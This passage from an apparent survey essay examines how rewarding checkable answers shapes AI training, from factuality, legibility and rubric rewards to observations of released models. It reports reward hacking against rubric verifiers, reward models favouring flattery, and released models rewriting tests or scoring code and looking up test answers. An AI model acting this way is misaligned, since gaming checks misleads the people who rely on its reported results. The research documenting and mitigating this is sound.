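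On questions that asked for explanations, the model's first answer was both plausible and supported 36.4% of the time after supervised training and 46.3% after reinforcement learning. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the figure rose to 66.9%. But support and plausibility did not always improve together. The share of answers that raters found plausible fell as the reward model chose among more answers from the reinforcement-trained version. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, for example, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

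The DeepMind team also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions and other false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. This version used only supervised training and a reward model to select answers, so the gap appeared without reinforcement learning.

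This is partly because of what people write down. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles exist to debunk the myth that they use only 10%. Some true claims can't be supported by any short quotation. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require a list of all the presidents' occupations. Advice about when to move a particular parent into a care home is also hard to support with a quotation, since no document discusses that parent. An accurate quotation can also mislead, for instance by reporting one study and leaving out several that failed to replicate it.

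### The accuracy cost of legibility

Prover-verifier games reward one model, the prover, for solutions that a weaker model can check, so they do not need a document to quote. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 and tested them only on toy yes-or-no problems, in which the prover learned to give convincing proofs for "yes". They also proved that the outcome depends on how the game is set up.

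Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models solving school mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem several times over, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and its answers were correct more often than the original model's. The contractors' judgements did not affect the reward, so legibility to humans had improved along with a rewarded quality without being rewarded itself, as the economic models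 predict for complements.

The price was accuracy of about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The reward that Kirchner and colleagues used in practice may account for part of the gap. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them relative to their average:

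| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.2 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.1 | −1 |

A correct solution that is hard to follow earns a lower reward than a convincing wrong one. The formal version of the game forbids this, but training went worse when the researchers tried a reward that always put correctness first. The prover soon developed separate styles for its honest and dishonest roles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style without learning to find errors.

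Training also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. In early rounds, the prover learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally made it harder to fool. However, a small pilot study found no clear improvement in the contractors' judgements, though it had design flaws and could not rule out an improvement.

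Researchers who found that training for legibility lowered accuracy suspected that their results overstated the loss, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* separated the two. A solver based on Llama-2-7B got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right. A translator then rewrote its solutions for a small verifier, and 56.9% were still right. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same starting model reached only 22.3%. The loss of accuracy therefore looks avoidable on these problems. But the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from using one text for both working and proof. The translator's proofs became shorter and better structured, but nobody tested whether people found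 them easier to check.

### Rewards based on approval

The usual alternative to a check is a reward model that predicts human approval. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether such models' ratings match people's preferences. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, with 100 answers per feature. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

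Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with most people's 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Lists were an exception, because the reward models strongly preferred them and people mostly did too.

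Some of these preferences seem to come from weaker human ones. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn such a modest tendency into a general rule. Adding examples in which the exaggerated version is the losing answer reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

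Bharadwaj and colleagues measured what reward models prefer but did not test how training on their scores changes a language model. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of training. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and its AlpacaEval score stayed about the same. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This reward put too little weight on accuracy, much as the factuality rewards did with relevance.

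Rewards for factuality and rewards for approval can both encourage vagueness. A vague statement is unlikely to fail a fact-check, and reward models tend to score many broad claims higher than a few specific ones. Adding an approval score to a factuality score may therefore do little to discourage vagueness, whereas a filter like the one Jiang and colleagues built targets it directly.

### Automated judges and small models

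Most of the win rates for factuality rewards come from language models judging the answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such models favour long answers more than people do. That preference may have inflated the 95% win rate Li and colleagues report for their checklist. It is less likely to explain the losses Chen and colleagues found, because the model with the lowest win rate made more supported claims than the original, and a preference for length would normally have helped it.

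There is less evidence from human evaluators. Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, citing an estimated cost of $4 to verify each long answer. The main human evaluations of GopherCite covered only 115 factual questions and 121 that asked for explanations. The contractors who read mathematical solutions had less than a minute for each, so the results may not apply to readers who have time to work through the steps.

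The factuality experiments also used models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Li and colleagues found similar gains from their combined reward at 7, 14 and 32 billion, but they varied the balance between truthfulness and coverage only at 14 billion. A larger model has more relevant facts to offer and might not need padding to raise its score. But it might also be better at finding what the checker overrates, so a leading system could lose either less or more usefulness than these small models did.

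## Training AI against written rubrics

Rubrics let developers reward qualities that a claim checker doesn't measure, such as completeness, tone and safety. In the first experiments, in 2025, models trained against rubrics gave better medical answers and followed instructions more closely. Experiments in 2026 showed that a model's rubric score can rise while judge models that aren't given the rubric begin to rate its answers below those of the untrained version.

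### From a list to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a verifier's decisions on the rubric's items into a reward with this formula:

reward = (Σ w·g over desirable items + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable items) / Σ |w| over all items

Here w is an item's weight, which is negative if the item describes a fault, and g is 1 if the verifier finds the item true of the answer and 0 if not. An answer therefore earns credit for each desirable feature it has and each fault it avoids, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

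*Rubrics as Rewards* gives an example about a man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 units, but doctors should start with about 150. A language model turned that answer into a rubric:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours | 5 |
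| Explains why doctors correct only part of the problem at first | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 |
| Interprets the blood test behind the calculation | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

The weights add up to 23, ignoring the minus sign. Under the formula above, an answer that gets everything right except the dose scores 18/23, or 0.78. A two-sentence answer that gives the correct dose and explains the danger of giving more scores 10/23, or 0.43, so training would favour the answer with the wrong dose.

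### Early gains

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, compared rubrics with a simpler reward in which a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. It tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the simple rating on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench is itself graded by rubric, so part of the larger gain may reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond can't have come from that, because the test is multiple choice. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark, rather than scoring the items separately and adding them up.

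Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to users' instructions. For each of 130,000 instructions, they had models write answers of varying quality, then had another model list the ways an answer could fail. A judge model scored each item on the resulting checklist, with help from a program for items that code could test, such as whether a text contains a given word.

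Of the methods compared, only checklist training improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five tests. On FollowBench, which sets tasks with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares replies to ordinary requests, the win rate rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. Training with a conventional reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a similar test, but made the trained model worse at following constraints.

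An instruction such as "translate this into Spanish in under 50 words" is already close to a checklist, so a checklist can cover most of what the user wants. But in the early runs, some models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct reply without unnecessary material, so their good results come from checklists that penalised padding.

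### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with about 26 rubric items. The verifier, the model that scored answers during training, was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric.

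Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the items that the verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier at about the same rate.

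The rising share of false credits doesn't by itself show that the answers were getting worse. As a model runs out of rubric items it can learn to genuinely satisfy, false credits will make up more of the new credits even if the number of false ones stays the same. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. That was still higher than before training. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

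The false credits divide almost evenly into three types. In the first, the verifier accepts an answer that covers only some parts of a rubric item. In the second, it credits something the answer implies but never states. In the third, it accepts a related idea, or a mere mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

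In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested for such mistakes by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular rubric item and deleting everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When a verifier gives the same credit with or without the required content, training does not favor answers that include it.

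The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on other answers, and the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as often as the panel members did. Some of the 15 to 21% may therefore be reasonable disagreement rather than error.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric omits something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original model with answers from the one trained with the strong medical verifier. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

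| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one in both subjects, but judges who were not given the rubric still preferred the original model. The economic models predict this result when a measure is accurate but incomplete.

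The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to rate a long list containing several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The correctness rating also depended on the number of false claims, so a longer answer could lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were true. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, but satisfying more of the rubric had no clear link to the proportion of false claims. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the questions.

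Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the kinds of items rubrics contain. Presence items reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. Absence items reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. Across 12,956 items, presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include far more easily than all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

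During training, the share of presence items the model satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers that satisfied more presence items also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these patterns are only correlations. They did not change the balance of items to see whether quality recovered, and they trained only one model in each setting.

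### Changing what the reward counts

Factuality rewards mostly made answers more accurate, though some made them less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric reward made answers longer and more complete, but with more errors in each. Both kinds of reward depend on checks, but their effects differed because the factuality rewards measured the share of claims that were supported, while the rubric reward mostly counted what an answer included. A general warning that models will drift toward checkable content isn't enough to predict which of these effects will occur.

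Ryu and colleagues supply the experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues left for later. They kept the rubric but added a measure of precision, defined as the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a grader matches sentences to rubric items, and each item has one unit of credit to divide among the sentences that address it. Five sentences making the same point get a fifth of a unit each, which may be too little for any of them to count as necessary. The reward then combines precision, P, with coverage of the rubric, R. If the two matter equally, it is:

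reward = 2·P·R / (P + R)

Suppose one answer covers 80% of the rubric, but only 20% of its sentences are correct and necessary. Another covers 70%, and 60% of its sentences are correct and necessary. A reward based only on coverage scores the first answer higher, but the combined reward gives the first 0.32 and the second 0.65.

The model trained with the ordinary coverage reward beat the original in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. The model trained with the combined reward won 68.0% and 74.1%. Its answers were less than half as long and covered about as much of the rubric. This result supports the claim that the missing penalty caused the decline much more strongly than a correlation would. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions to the judge favour concise answers, but the combined-reward model also beat the original when the researchers changed them.

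### When easy points replace the important one

Adding up items also lets an answer make up for a missing decision with several easy points, as in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters in medical training. With training, a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Doctors wrote those criteria to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

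Before training the model, the researchers measured the incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it.

They then trained models on the same items, combined in different ways. Grouping related items and giving credit only if an answer satisfied the whole group recovered a third of the lost score on the doctors' criteria. Having the judge mark the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single mark worked best. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference, so length alone did not explain the low score.

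The full repair also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that meets the clause loses all the group's credit. This repair raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1, though its answers were cautious and covered less.

The decline occurred only in some subjects. Two judge models that had no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing and usually preferred its general conversation, but both preferred the untrained model in medicine. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other 90%, so a study with a single judge could have concluded either that training helped or that it hurt.

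### Making the verifier harder to exploit

A model can exploit a verifier's mistake most easily when the same rubric item earns credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30 to 50% of the items from the reward at each step. A stock phrase that satisfies one item earns nothing when that item is missing. All the answers compared at a given step are scored on the same remaining items, so the comparison stays fair.

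A stronger judge that did not influence training also scored the results. In an ordinary medical run, the score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, randomly removing rubric items raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on difficult HealthBench questions and 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items removed, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run. Another attempted fix, which gave more weight to items that distinguished one answer from another, did worse than no fix.

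The ordinary ResearchQA run peaked at 67.5%, whereas the run with half the items removed averaged 57.4% late in training. A developer would therefore gain more by stopping an ordinary run at its peak than by removing items, but finding the peak with the stronger judge is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when they hide the rubric. The drop shrinks while the model is learning the rubric's requirements. In all their runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

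Fan and Yoon instead have the verifier score each item on whether the answer contains the required content, whether that content satisfies the item, and whether the evidence supports it. The item's credit is the lowest of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for missing content. The full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test with expert-labelled answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary rubric training. It raised accuracy scores on difficult HealthBench questions by about 2.5 to 3.2 points. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once. For one of the three models, a different training algorithm did slightly better on HealthBench than the full method.

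### Repairing the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues found that a model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not its training rubrics included absence items. They suspect that a language model writing a rubric can't easily foresee the mistakes another model will make. HealthBench gives about three-quarters of its weight to presence items, so its scores may not reflect the full benefit of absence items.

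Developers can instead wait for mistakes to appear and revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and uses the differences to write new items. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon's method rewrites unclear items and gives more weight to the types of item the model keeps failing. A model trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on difficult HealthBench questions. A new model trained on the finished rubric from the start scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The revisions seem to help by responding to a particular model's mistakes, so another developer can't simply reuse the final rubric.

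In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies every item but contains a serious flaw, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric to catch that flaw. For example, a rubric that only asks for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. After several rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass. They had hardly any more items than before, so most of the gain came from better items.

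The researchers used these rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 everyday requests. Their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style. They call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. Rubrics written in a single pass also improved all three models on AlpacaEval. So ordinary rubric training can produce answers that judges who haven't seen the rubric prefer, at least when training is short and the requests are simpler than medical questions.

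## Observations of released AI models and AI research

Companies train their released models on more data and a wider range of tasks than the rubric and factuality experiments used. If rewarding checkable answers causes measurability bias in practice, the bias should be visible in those models and in the work people do with them. Its cause is harder to identify because companies usually change several things at once between models.

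### Reasoning models and false claims

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which can be checked. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, alongside ordinary models from the same companies. They gave the models the six sets of factual questions from their own training experiments and used GPT-4o to compare each reasoning model's answers with those of its ordinary counterpart.

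| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (ordinary) | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (ordinary) | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, had lower precision on all six sets than V3 and Qwen 2.5, respectively. R1 also made fewer supported claims than V3. QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, but its unsupported claims rose by a larger proportion. On LongFact, a set of questions about particular concepts and objects, the precision figures imply roughly 33 unsupported claims per answer from QwQ and 12 from Qwen 2.5.

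GPT-4o, acting as the judge, still rated the reasoning models as more useful, although they were less accurate. Critics of rewarding checkable answers expect such models to be more accurate but less useful. GPT-4o may have overrated the reasoning models, since language models tend to favour long answers and are unreliable at spotting false claims.

Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code led developers to overlook factuality, which would be a case of neglect. The models' written reasoning offers some support. In an existing collection of reasoning examples, mostly about mathematics and code, common strategies were calculating, self-checking and backtracking. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for factuality did more summarising, defining and comparing. It also made far fewer false claims than the model it was trained from, so long reasoning does not have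 to make answers less accurate.

But this remains a hypothesis, because Chen and colleagues compared finished models. The training data, the choice of tasks and the reward all changed between the ordinary and reasoning versions, and any of them could have lowered precision. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reward. Half of each group would also train on factual questions.

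### Answers in place of "I don't know"

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the effects of imitation from those of reward. They accept that automatically checkable rewards improve models' mathematics and programming, but argue that developers seldom account for the drawbacks, one of which is that models stop admitting when they don't know an answer.

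A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would average −0.8 and abstaining would be better.

Tu and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the factual questions that every model in a group attempted. They also calculated calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 80% confident but right 20% of the time has an error of 0.6.

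| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, trained by imitation | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, trained by reinforcement | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, trained by imitation | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, trained by reinforcement | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
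| DeepSeek V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen models almost stopped abstaining without becoming more accurate. Those trained by imitation changed about as much as those trained by reinforcement, so a model can come to abstain less without being rewarded itself. However, the imitation-trained models learned from R1's answers and may have copied a tendency that R1 acquired through rewards.

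R1 was more accurate than V3 on the shared questions, and its confidence was more realistic. But Chen and colleagues found that a larger share of R1's claims than V3's were false in long answers. Reasoning training may help a model recall one fact while making a page of facts less reliable, so testing only short or only long answers would give a misleading picture of its effect on factuality.

Tu and colleagues say these drawbacks are not inevitable or unique to checkable rewards, since similar problems follow heavy imitation training and training from human feedback. The evidence on following instructions is also mixed. Some studies found that reasoning training made models worse at following a requested format. Tests on IFBench, which has 58 unfamiliar constraints, showed that models overfit to the constraints they had practised, but that reinforcement learning could help them handle new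 ones.

The benefits are easy to overstate too. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 83%. A developer who gives the trained model more attempts than the original model will therefore find an improvement that training did not cause. When Tu and colleagues matched the number of attempts, the instructions and the version of each test, several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared. But other research they review found that long training with well-designed rewards produced solutions that the original model did not find even with many attempts.

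### Cheating on tests

Released models also game checks outright. NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples in late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen models rewrite the tests or scoring code that graded them. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up test answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the tests, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Coding agents found bug fixes by searching the project's history, which included later versions.

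Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, built "impossible" versions of common tests to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This is strong evidence of gaming, because a model cannot pass an impossible test honestly. It does not show that rewards taught the models to cheat, although NIST notes that the models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training.

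Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The cheating on tests supports the second claim. The first is Christiano's judgement, because the tests do not show what developers rewarded during training.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

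On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

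The release is a good argument that checkable work can be the most valuable work. When a problem has been open for decades, mathematicians mostly need a correct solution, so checking correctness measures something very close to the goal. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that the collection contains "astonishing and important mathematics". They also discuss an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model found solutions that blow up in finite time. People could barely understand the written proof, but a Lean version left little doubt that it was correct.

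Checking a result adds less when nobody doubted it. Anthropic's Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already accepted. Avigad and colleagues think the code probably has little lasting value. Another team, working on a known result about packing spheres, received a finished AI-written proof but threw it away because it was too much trouble to clean up. Mathematicians want to reuse such proofs to generalise results and find connections, but a correctness check does not measure how easy a proof is to reuse.

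Avigad and colleagues also call most of the October write-ups "impenetrable". Similarly, in an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model rewarded only for correct answers became hard to understand. But OpenAI's announcement does not describe how its model was trained, and the company may have published the papers before anyone had edited them. It has promised clearer explanations in future releases and money for workshops on understanding the results. AI mathematics can be both checkable and useful to readers. Avigad and colleagues praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, for adding to understanding, and other mathematicians have since built on them.

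Even a checker that makes no mistakes can verify the wrong statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that someone had accidentally made too easy. A person therefore still has to compare the Lean statement with the intended theorem.

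For about 38 of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the computer check does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so this isn't gaming, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could be misled.

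### Papers that their authors cannot explain

An author can also bring a correct proof to a conference without understanding it. The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without knowing the field or why anyone studies the problem. The committee expects such authors to struggle with basic questions about their own results, which would defeat one purpose of the conference.

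In response, the committee requires a video in which an author explains the paper. It also limits each author to five submissions and publishes the papers under their authors' names. Reviewers still evaluate the paper itself, but may use the video when they suspect that the authors don't understand their own work. In the terms of the economic models, the committee has added a measure of a neglected quality, though an imperfect one, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI system.

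STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665 submissions, about double the 800 or so that each of the previous two conferences received. Reviewers therefore have much more to read, but the count doesn't measure how many authors fail to understand their work. The committee was describing a risk it expected, and the videos may provide the first evidence of how common the problem is.

This form of neglect can occur even when the AI model's training has no flaw. Researchers earn recognition for solving open problems, and until recently they usually had to understand a problem to solve it. AI has made this less often true, so a published solution is now weaker evidence that its author understands the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal failure, because AI lets researchers produce papers without the process that made papers evidence of understanding.

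### Measuring AI progress

Estimates of how fast AI is improving also depend heavily on tasks that are easy to score. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it as the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the basis for the estimate.

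Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If so, the index partly measures how much each company tunes its models to benchmarks.

Later in November, METR published its latest evaluations of skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that called for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than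 people. But models' judgement is improving too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates with internal company data on the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Tasks inside a company are often messier as well as harder to check, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of checkability.

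A model can be worse at judgement than at coding without coding rewards having harmed its judgement. Researchers could detect neglect among British family doctors only because they had records from before the payments began. A similar test for AI would need a long record of performance on judgement tasks under different rewards. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because people have to score much of that work.

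## How trained models differ from institutions

Schools, armies and trained models can all drift toward what someone measures, but not always for the same reasons. An officer may fear dismissal and a teacher may run out of time, while a model has neither problem. Institutions are therefore a better guide to AI behavior when both drift for the same reason.

### A general theory of proxy failure

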